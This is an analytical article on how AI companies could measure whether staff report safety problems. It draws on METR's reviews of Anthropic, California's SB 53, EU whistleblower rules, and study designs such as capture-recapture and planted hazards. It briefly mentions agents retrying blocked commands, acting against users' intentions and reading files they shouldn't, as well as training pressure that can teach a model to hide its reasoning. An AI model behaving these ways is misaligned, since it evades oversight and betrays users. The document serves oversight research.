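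The most natural explanation is that staff had little to report in this category and raised what they had in chat. That fits the employee's account of posting in Slack. It also fits a review from a year later, when Anthropic let an instance of its Claude Mythos 5 model read internal Slack channels and documents to review a draft of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review described the decision to raise the official risk level from "very low" to "low" as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. People who argue with senior colleagues about catastrophic risk don't seem too frightened to speak. However, arguing about a risk rating is different from reporting that a colleague broke the rules, and senior staff risk less by speaking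 up than others do.

The problems may also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate and test its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the traffic never reached any reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

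The gap was open while METR was asking about whistleblowing. It concerned biological weapons, not sabotage, so Anthropic's answer was still accurate. But it shows that a serious reportable problem can last eleven months at a company with an anonymous reporting line and plenty of outspoken staff. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about. In April 2026 it also learned that a few contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use, but the tip came from outside the company, so a count of staff reports would miss it too.

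In a smaller example from METR's review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. METR's request for details, rather than a hotline report, led Anthropic to look again, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report. The first answer may not have breached any policy, and perhaps no employee knew it was wrong.

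METR had little chance to check Anthropic's statement that it had found no incidents. Anthropic let METR interview staff who had not seen the company's answers to a list of METR's technical assumptions, and asked for volunteers in Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though there may have been reports that the volunteer never heard about. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that its statements about finding none would be more convincing.

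In early 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 16 surveyed staff thought Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR (2026) pointed out that five of the 16 had first given a more positive answer: three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, which the final figure alone does not show. They may have misunderstood the question the first time. METR thought the follow-up might also have put pressure on them, but was very uncertain how much.

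METR's review of the August 2026 risk report was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. With that access, reviewers can assess the company's argument, but they can't establish how many staff tried to report something.

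### What California requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large AI developers their first specific duties towards staff who report catastrophic risks. Developers must provide an anonymous reporting route if they train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

The law protects "covered employees", whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer would qualify if she runs or checks the biological weapons tests. A colleague in billing who happened to notice the same gap probably would not, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect him. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

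The law requires an anonymous route only for reports about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most near misses fall far below that threshold. For example, an agent that retries a blocked command 40 times is worth reporting, but the law doesn't require an anonymous route for that report.

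For reports that qualify, the company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and its response. These updates partly make up for the missing deadline in OpenAI's policy. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

This last duty means that somebody at each large developer has to gather these reports four times a year, so the companies should already know how many they receive, at least through this channel. The duty may also affect how many reports staff send. Directors who see the reports might insist on fixing the problems, which would encourage staff to send more. A manager who doesn't want the board to read about his team might instead urge people to "just talk to me first", which would lower the count.

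A company may not punish a covered employee for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent her from making one. If she sues, she must first show that the report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

That rule would help when the motive is hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026. In the preceding weeks she had opposed the launch of a product and warned that it could endanger children. OpenAI denied that her firing was connected to this and accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 might not have protected her even if she was right about the company's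 motive, because harm to children from a chatbot usually doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

From January 2027, the California Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will be useful, but it will cover reports made to the state, not reports made inside companies. The number of reports to the state could fall because staff trust their companies more and take problems to Compliance instead, or because they have become too frightened to report anywhere.

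### European and federal rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than SB 53. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries extends its protections to former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, among others. The directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act.

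It requires organisations to keep a record of every report they receive through these channels, so a European count should at least be possible. It also requires national governments to send the European Commission yearly statistics on whistleblowing where they have them, but those cover reports to public authorities. As in California, the government collects figures only on reports that leave the company.

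The EU has come close to writing Edmondson's prediction into its guidance. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists, as one indicator of a healthy risk culture, that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on what they report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Whether the company acts on reports is important because staff can file many reports that nobody answers, as Macrae complains happens in hospitals. Even so, a company that resolves nearly everything by discussion would look worse on this test than it deserves.

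The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report that AI endangers the public or national security, whether they report inside the company or to the government, and it would prevent companies from using contracts to remove those rights. Protection was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the pending legislation. They argue that ordinary whistleblower laws are a poor fit because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet.

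If Congress passed such a law, reports might rise for reasons unrelated to any particular company's culture. If every company's count rose by about the same proportion after the law took effect, the law would be a better explanation than five simultaneous improvements in management.

### The call for usage statistics

AIWI's campaign for published policies also asked companies for evidence that their systems work, including how often staff use them. Usage statistics would show whether anyone relied on what the policies promise.

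A company has some fair reasons to keep the figures private. If it disclosed that it had received one report about biological testing in the spring, the four people who could have written it would all come under suspicion. Journalists might present a rise from 20 reports to 40 as evidence that the company is out of control, even if the increase came from a better reporting form. Lawyers may worry that plaintiffs could use a published number to work out which documents to ask for.

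The risk to individuals is the most serious of these, but it only justifies limiting publication to yearly totals in broad categories. Trade secrets are a weaker excuse. OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal them, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security. That could justify keeping the contents of a report private, but a competitor or foreign spy would probably learn little from a total such as 40 reports.

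Without usage figures, outsiders have to rely on the companies' word and on the cases that become public. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in October show why self-policing is dangerous. Usage figures wouldn't show who was right about those dismissals. A total published alone would also be easy to misread, because forty reports would be alarming on a line reserved for breaches of a safety framework but might be a low monthly count for a suggestion forum.

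## How the prediction could be tested at AI companies

Even if Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI all gave a researcher a culture score and a reporting rate, six companies would be too few to test the prediction. With six companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual 5% significance level, which means that chance alone would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, no more than 5% of the time. In the English hospitals, the strongest correlation between reporting rates and staff opinion was 0.26.

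| Companies or teams compared | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 7% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 115 | 0.18 | 80% |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, but a study of nine would be barely more informative than a study of six. If a study of either size found no support for the prediction, people who believe it could reasonably keep believing it. More years of data wouldn't help much either, because a company's culture this year is probably close to its culture last year.

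### Comparing teams inside one company

A large AI company could have 60 teams. Their members have signed similar contracts, use the same hotline and have read the same news about dismissals, so these things can't explain much of the difference in reporting between teams. Edmondson found that psychological safety varies a good deal between teams in one company, so the teams should differ enough to compare.

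Small teams produce noisy data. Suppose each team has eight people, and the teams' long-run averages vary around four reports a year with a standard deviation of 1.5. Chance would add variation with a standard deviation of about 2, more than the real differences between teams. If culture and the long-run rate had a true correlation of 0.40, one year of data would typically show a correlation of about 0.24, just short of statistical significance, and two years would show about 0.29.

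Teams also do different work, and one that runs agents all day will see more misbehaviour than one that negotiates office leases, however candid each team is. The researcher could compare evaluation teams only with each other, but if the company has 20 of them, the correlation needed goes back up to 0.44.

It is also hard to keep answers anonymous in a team of six, where a detail such as four years of service may identify someone to her manager. If frightened teams give flattering answers for this reason, they will have high culture scores but few reports, and the prediction will seem to fail. An outside researcher should therefore hold the answers and give the company only the overall result.

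Comparing teams also can't show the effect of contracts that all the teams share. If a secrecy agreement frightens everyone equally, every team will report less, but the correlation between culture and reporting may not change. Repeating the study at several companies would help a little. With six companies, for example, the chance of finding a positive correlation at all of them would be 1 in 64 if culture and reporting were unrelated.

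### Estimating what staff miss from two sources

Even a strong correlation wouldn't explain why some teams report more, because the number of reports depends on both how many things go wrong and what share of them staff report. Epidemiologists separate these factors using capture-recapture, a method that compares two incomplete lists of the same events.

Suppose staff at an AI company report 40 events in a year. Independent auditors search the agents' logs and release records without seeing the reports, and they find 50 events. Ten events are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 10 of the auditors' 50, or 20%. If they reported the same share of everything else, their 40 reports are 20% of the total, and the company had 200 events:

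total events = staff reports × audit findings ÷ events on both lists = 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

Staff and auditors together found 80 different events, so about 120 were missed by both. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

An overlap of only ten events gives a rough estimate. The capture fraction could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which would mean between about 120 and 360 events. There would be too few events to estimate the fraction separately for each of 60 teams, but the researcher could pool the 20 teams with the highest culture scores and compare them with the 20 lowest. If auditors found 150 events in each group, and staff had reported 30% of them in one group and 15% in the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.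 With only 50 events in each group, the same difference would not be statistically significant.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an event more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false. Staff and auditors will both notice an agent that crashes a server, and both may miss one that quietly reads a file it shouldn't. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which is about deaths at work in Norway, explains that this kind of overlap makes the estimated total too low. The capture fraction then looks too high.

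The error can be large. Suppose there really are 200 events, of which 50 are obvious and 150 subtle:

| | Events | Staff report | Auditors find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 35 | 21 |
| Subtle | 150 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 50 | 22 |

The formula now gives 40 × 50 ÷ 22, or about 91 events, and a capture fraction of 44% instead of 20%. Applying it separately to each kind of event gives the correct totals, 50 and 150, but in practice an estimate based on one shared event would be unreliable.

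The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if engineers don't bother to report what they know a monitor has already flagged, and the auditors rely on that monitor, because the engineers' reports and the auditors' findings will then overlap too little.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that checking whether two sources are independent requires a third, and recommends using at least three. An AI company could use staff reports, a log audit and an outside reviewer's findings. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it noticed some minor misbehaviour that the company's own alignment assessment had missed. By the same reasoning, though without a calculation, METR suspected that there was more.

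*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) used the method to compare groups of workers. It matched the national injury register, to which employers report, with claims that workers made directly to an insurer. It estimated that 22.6% of injuries among workers with insecure, poorly paid jobs appeared in neither source, compared with 15.0% among workers with secure jobs. The estimate was 3.4% for injuries that led to a hospital stay and 18.1% for those that needed no hospital or specialist care.

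Both Swedish lists depend on the injured worker telling someone, so neither would include an injury that a frightened worker hid from everyone. The true shares are therefore probably higher. AI companies have an advantage because an agent's log exists whether or not anyone is afraid. But a manager pressing someone to drop a concern wouldn't appear in the logs, so the estimate would cover only the kinds of events that leave a record.

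### How the auditors would find events

AI companies produce too many logs for anyone to read them all, and hospitals have the same problem with patients' charts. Hospital reviewers often search first for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, and then read only the charts that contain one. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reports picked up about 4% of the harm that this method found. At an AI company, a trigger might be a blocked network request or a missing entry in a release record. Two people should judge each case separately, since reviewers can disagree about what counts as a safety problem.

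Observers could also work alongside a team for a month. *Trust but verify* describes such a check on a circumcision programme in Zimbabwe, where researchers reviewed patients alongside staff and found higher complication rates than the official database showed. They also compared six sets of records from each clinic for the same three months. At one clinic, the number of complications ranged from zero to five depending on the form. The forms all agreed at only one clinic, which had recorded no complications. An AI company should expect similar discrepancies if it keeps separate tallies for its hotline, forum and incident tracker, and the researcher should decide which tally to use before looking at any of them.

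### Asking staff what they saw

A cheaper approach is to ask people anonymously what they saw and didn't report. *Obscured by administrative data?* describes a survey of a random sample of 2,000 nurses and care assistants at two large hospitals in the Boston area. The researchers asked whether they had been injured at work in the past year and whether they had reported it. Nearly 80% responded, and the researchers also had the official injury records.

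The Boston question covered only injuries that had led to medical advice, treatment or lost work time. A question for AI staff should be equally concrete. If it is about "safety concerns", someone who thinks a late test is trivial will answer that she saw none. Better questions would be how many late or missing tests she came across, how many she told anyone about, and whom she told.

The answers give the share of noticed events that staff report, and asking staff whom they told shows how many events they mentioned only to a colleague. The answers don't cover events that nobody noticed. A researcher also can't add them up to get the total number of events, because ten engineers may have seen the same agent misbehave. People also forget events, probably minor ones first.

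Researchers running an anonymous survey also have to verify that respondents work at the company. AIWI's survey of AI company staff includes trivial questions that only an insider could easily answer, and AIWI checks for inconsistent responses. It intends to publish a report on the results. But anyone at the six companies can choose to take part, and people with a grievance may be more likely to do so. A random sample like the one in Boston would be more reliable, though it would need a company's cooperation.

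Asking workers about fear in general is less useful than asking whether they fear using a particular reporting channel. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Some of them may still have written to compliance afterwards, since filling in a form is probably easier than speaking up in front of colleagues.

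The Future of Life Institute suggests, as a benchmark for the culture score, that at least 70% of staff should agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This is a reasonable standard for a company but a poor measure for testing the prediction. If 75% of 900 product staff and 30% of 100 safety staff agree, the company passes with 70.5%, although most of its safety staff do not agree.

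### Scenarios and planted hazards

A researcher could remove differences in exposure by describing the same case to all staff and asking whom they would tell. The case could read: "You find that nobody ran a required biological weapons test on a model that customers have been using since its release last week." The options would include a colleague, a manager, compliance, the hotline and nobody.

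The researcher can then vary the details at random. Half the staff might read that an automated script skipped the test, and the other half that their manager approved the release without the test. If people on one team would report the script but not the manager, fear is a likely explanation. If they wouldn't report either, they may not think a missing test is worth reporting. The weakness is that people may overestimate their courage, especially when answering carries no risk.

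Researchers can measure what people do by planting hazards. They secretly put a harmless problem in front of a team, such as a fake log in which an agent uses a password it shouldn't have, and see whether anyone reports it. They know exactly how many problems they planted, so they don't need to estimate the capture fraction for them. With about 100 planted hazards in each of two groups, they could distinguish 60% reporting from 40% about four times in five.

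These tests have ethical drawbacks. They deceive staff and take up time that could be spent on real problems. They could also destroy the trust that the study is meant to measure, particularly if a manager learns who missed a hazard. Perhaps the worst outcome would be for an engineer to see a real break-in and assume it's another test.

A company could reduce these harms by warning everyone that tests will happen during the year and by promising never to record who missed one. Someone in compliance should know about every planted hazard so that nobody spends long investigating it. An ethics board from outside the company should also approve the plan. Even then, planting fake problems in a system that controls live models seems too dangerous. Using old transcripts or a training exercise would be safer, though staff might notice the difference.

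### Fixing the predictions before looking

The three views lead to different expectations for these tests, and researchers should write them down before anyone sees the data.

| Test | If more reports mean a healthier culture | If more reports mean more danger | If the rate alone means nothing certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture score against reporting rate | Both rise together | The rate falls as the score rises | The direction differs between kinds of team |
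| Culture score against capture fraction, from two sources | Both rise together | Little or no link | They may rise together, but the rate doesn't follow |
| Culture score against estimated number of events | Weak link | Far fewer events where the score is high | Fewer events, roughly cancelling out better reporting |
| Share of noticed events that staff say they reported | Higher in high-scoring teams | Similar everywhere | Varies for many reasons besides fear |
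| Scenario questions | High-scoring teams choose a counted channel more often | Teams answer alike | High-scoring teams often choose a colleague, so no report enters the count |
| Planted hazards | High-scoring teams report more | Teams report about the same share | The share is a poor guide to a team's reporting rate |

The correlation with the reporting rate is the least informative test on its own, because a result near zero could come from noise or from two effects that cancel out. The two-source estimate is the most informative because it separates the number of events from the share that staff report.

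The plan should also specify how each quantity will be calculated. A researcher who can choose among three measures of exposure, three time periods and two kinds of report has 18 possible analyses. If these were independent and there was no real link, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be about 60%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

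A sceptic could object that the prediction is worthless because any result can be made to fit it. A rise in reports can be explained by a better culture, a fall by a better culture preventing the events that would have been reported, and no change by people reporting in chat instead. This is a fair complaint about much commentary on safety reporting, which tends to find the encouraging explanation after the number is known.

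The theory predicts a definite direction once the conditions are stated, so researchers must fix that direction in advance. For example, they could use last year's audit to sort kinds of event by the share that staff reported. If staff reported less than a third of agents' minor rule-breaking, teams with higher culture scores should report more of it per agent run this year. If staff already reported over 80% of skipped tests, that share has little room to rise, so higher-scoring teams should report fewer. If both predictions failed, researchers could not defend the theory by claiming afterwards that the company had reached the stage where a better culture lowers reporting rates.

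The plan should also list which results would be too weak to count. If the correlation across 60 teams were zero, the true correlation could still plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.25. That result would be evidence against a strong link but would not rule out a modest one.

If a company publishes a target number of reports during the study, the target could change what gets reported, because managers can meet it by asking for trivial reports.

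### What a failed prediction would show

If a large enough study finds that teams with higher culture survey scores don't file more reports, the problem could be the survey, the theory or the count of reports. Each problem would produce different evidence.

To check the survey, researchers could see whether members of the same team give similar answers. If teammates disagree as much as people on different teams do, the score isn't measuring anything the team shares. Researchers could also ask an observer who hasn't seen the scores to rate each team, as Edmondson did on the hospital wards. They shouldn't judge the survey by whether high-scoring teams report more planted hazards, because the theory predicts that they will, and researchers could then throw out every questionnaire that disagreed with the theory.

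The count is easier to check. If high-scoring teams raise more concerns in chat, the predicted link should appear once the researchers add a sample of those messages to the total. They could also check whether a new form, a new monitor or a change in the rules affected the count during the study. If the count missed most of the concerns people raised, the failed prediction is weak evidence about culture.

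If the survey and the count both pass, part of the theory is probably wrong, and the two-source estimate can show which part. High-scoring teams may report a larger share of events but have so many fewer events that their rate is no higher. In that case, culture does encourage reporting, and only the claim about the rate is wrong. If high-scoring teams don't report a larger share, the central idea that people report more when they have less to fear has failed, at least at that company.

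| Evidence | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| Teammates' answers don't agree, or an observer ranks the teams differently | Survey |
| Adding chat messages restores the predicted link | Count |
| High-scoring teams report a larger share of far fewer events | The step from culture to the rate |
| High-scoring teams report no larger share, and the other checks pass | The link between culture and reporting |

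More than one of these may be true at once. A company with a poor questionnaire may well also have a poor count, in which case the study would test very little.

### The data that exist now

Most of the data are inside the companies. Compliance teams and hotline providers hold the reports, engineers hold the agents' logs, and SB 53 requires large developers to gather some reports for their directors. The records may also be split within a company. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal whistleblowing policy covering violations of law and company standards, in addition to its published policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A researcher who asked only for reports under the published policy would miss those made under the internal one.

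In its index, the institute favours companies publishing the number of reports, their topics and what the company did about them. It also looks for the share of anonymous reports and evidence of whether employees know about and trust the system. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so the practice is not unusual. All nine AI companies scored 0 out of 10 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. This doesn't prove that they measure nothing, because the institute gave a zero wherever it had no information. In its questionnaire, the institute asks companies many questions about their whistleblowing policies but not how many reports they received. It could easily add that question.

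In its October 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to document incidents better and suggested that it share those records with reviewers. A company's statement that it found no incidents is much more informative if the company can show how it looked for them.

In the same review, METR proposed that Anthropic test its automated monitors against incidents that people had identified, which resembles the two-source estimate, or against models deliberately trained to misbehave, which resembles the planted hazard. METR also considered testing the monitors with its own examples of bad behaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. Anyone comparing staff reports with an audit would face the same difficulty if the two used different definitions of an event.

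After the attack on Hugging Face, METR extended its request to the whole industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log agents' misbehaviour and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would be able to interview staff and search training data to see how often similar incidents had happened. The interviews could also establish who noticed an incident and whether they told anyone, though studying only the worst cases would provide little information about ordinary near misses.

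METR already has some of this material. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they monitored those models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The incidents aren't a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how many each company had.

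METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If it also collected staff reports and a random sample of agent logs from each company, it would have the two lists needed for the estimate. But in the pilot, companies could redact private information or withdraw without a public announcement, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Under those rules, a company with an embarrassing capture fraction could leave the study, and the remaining companies would look better than the industry as a whole.
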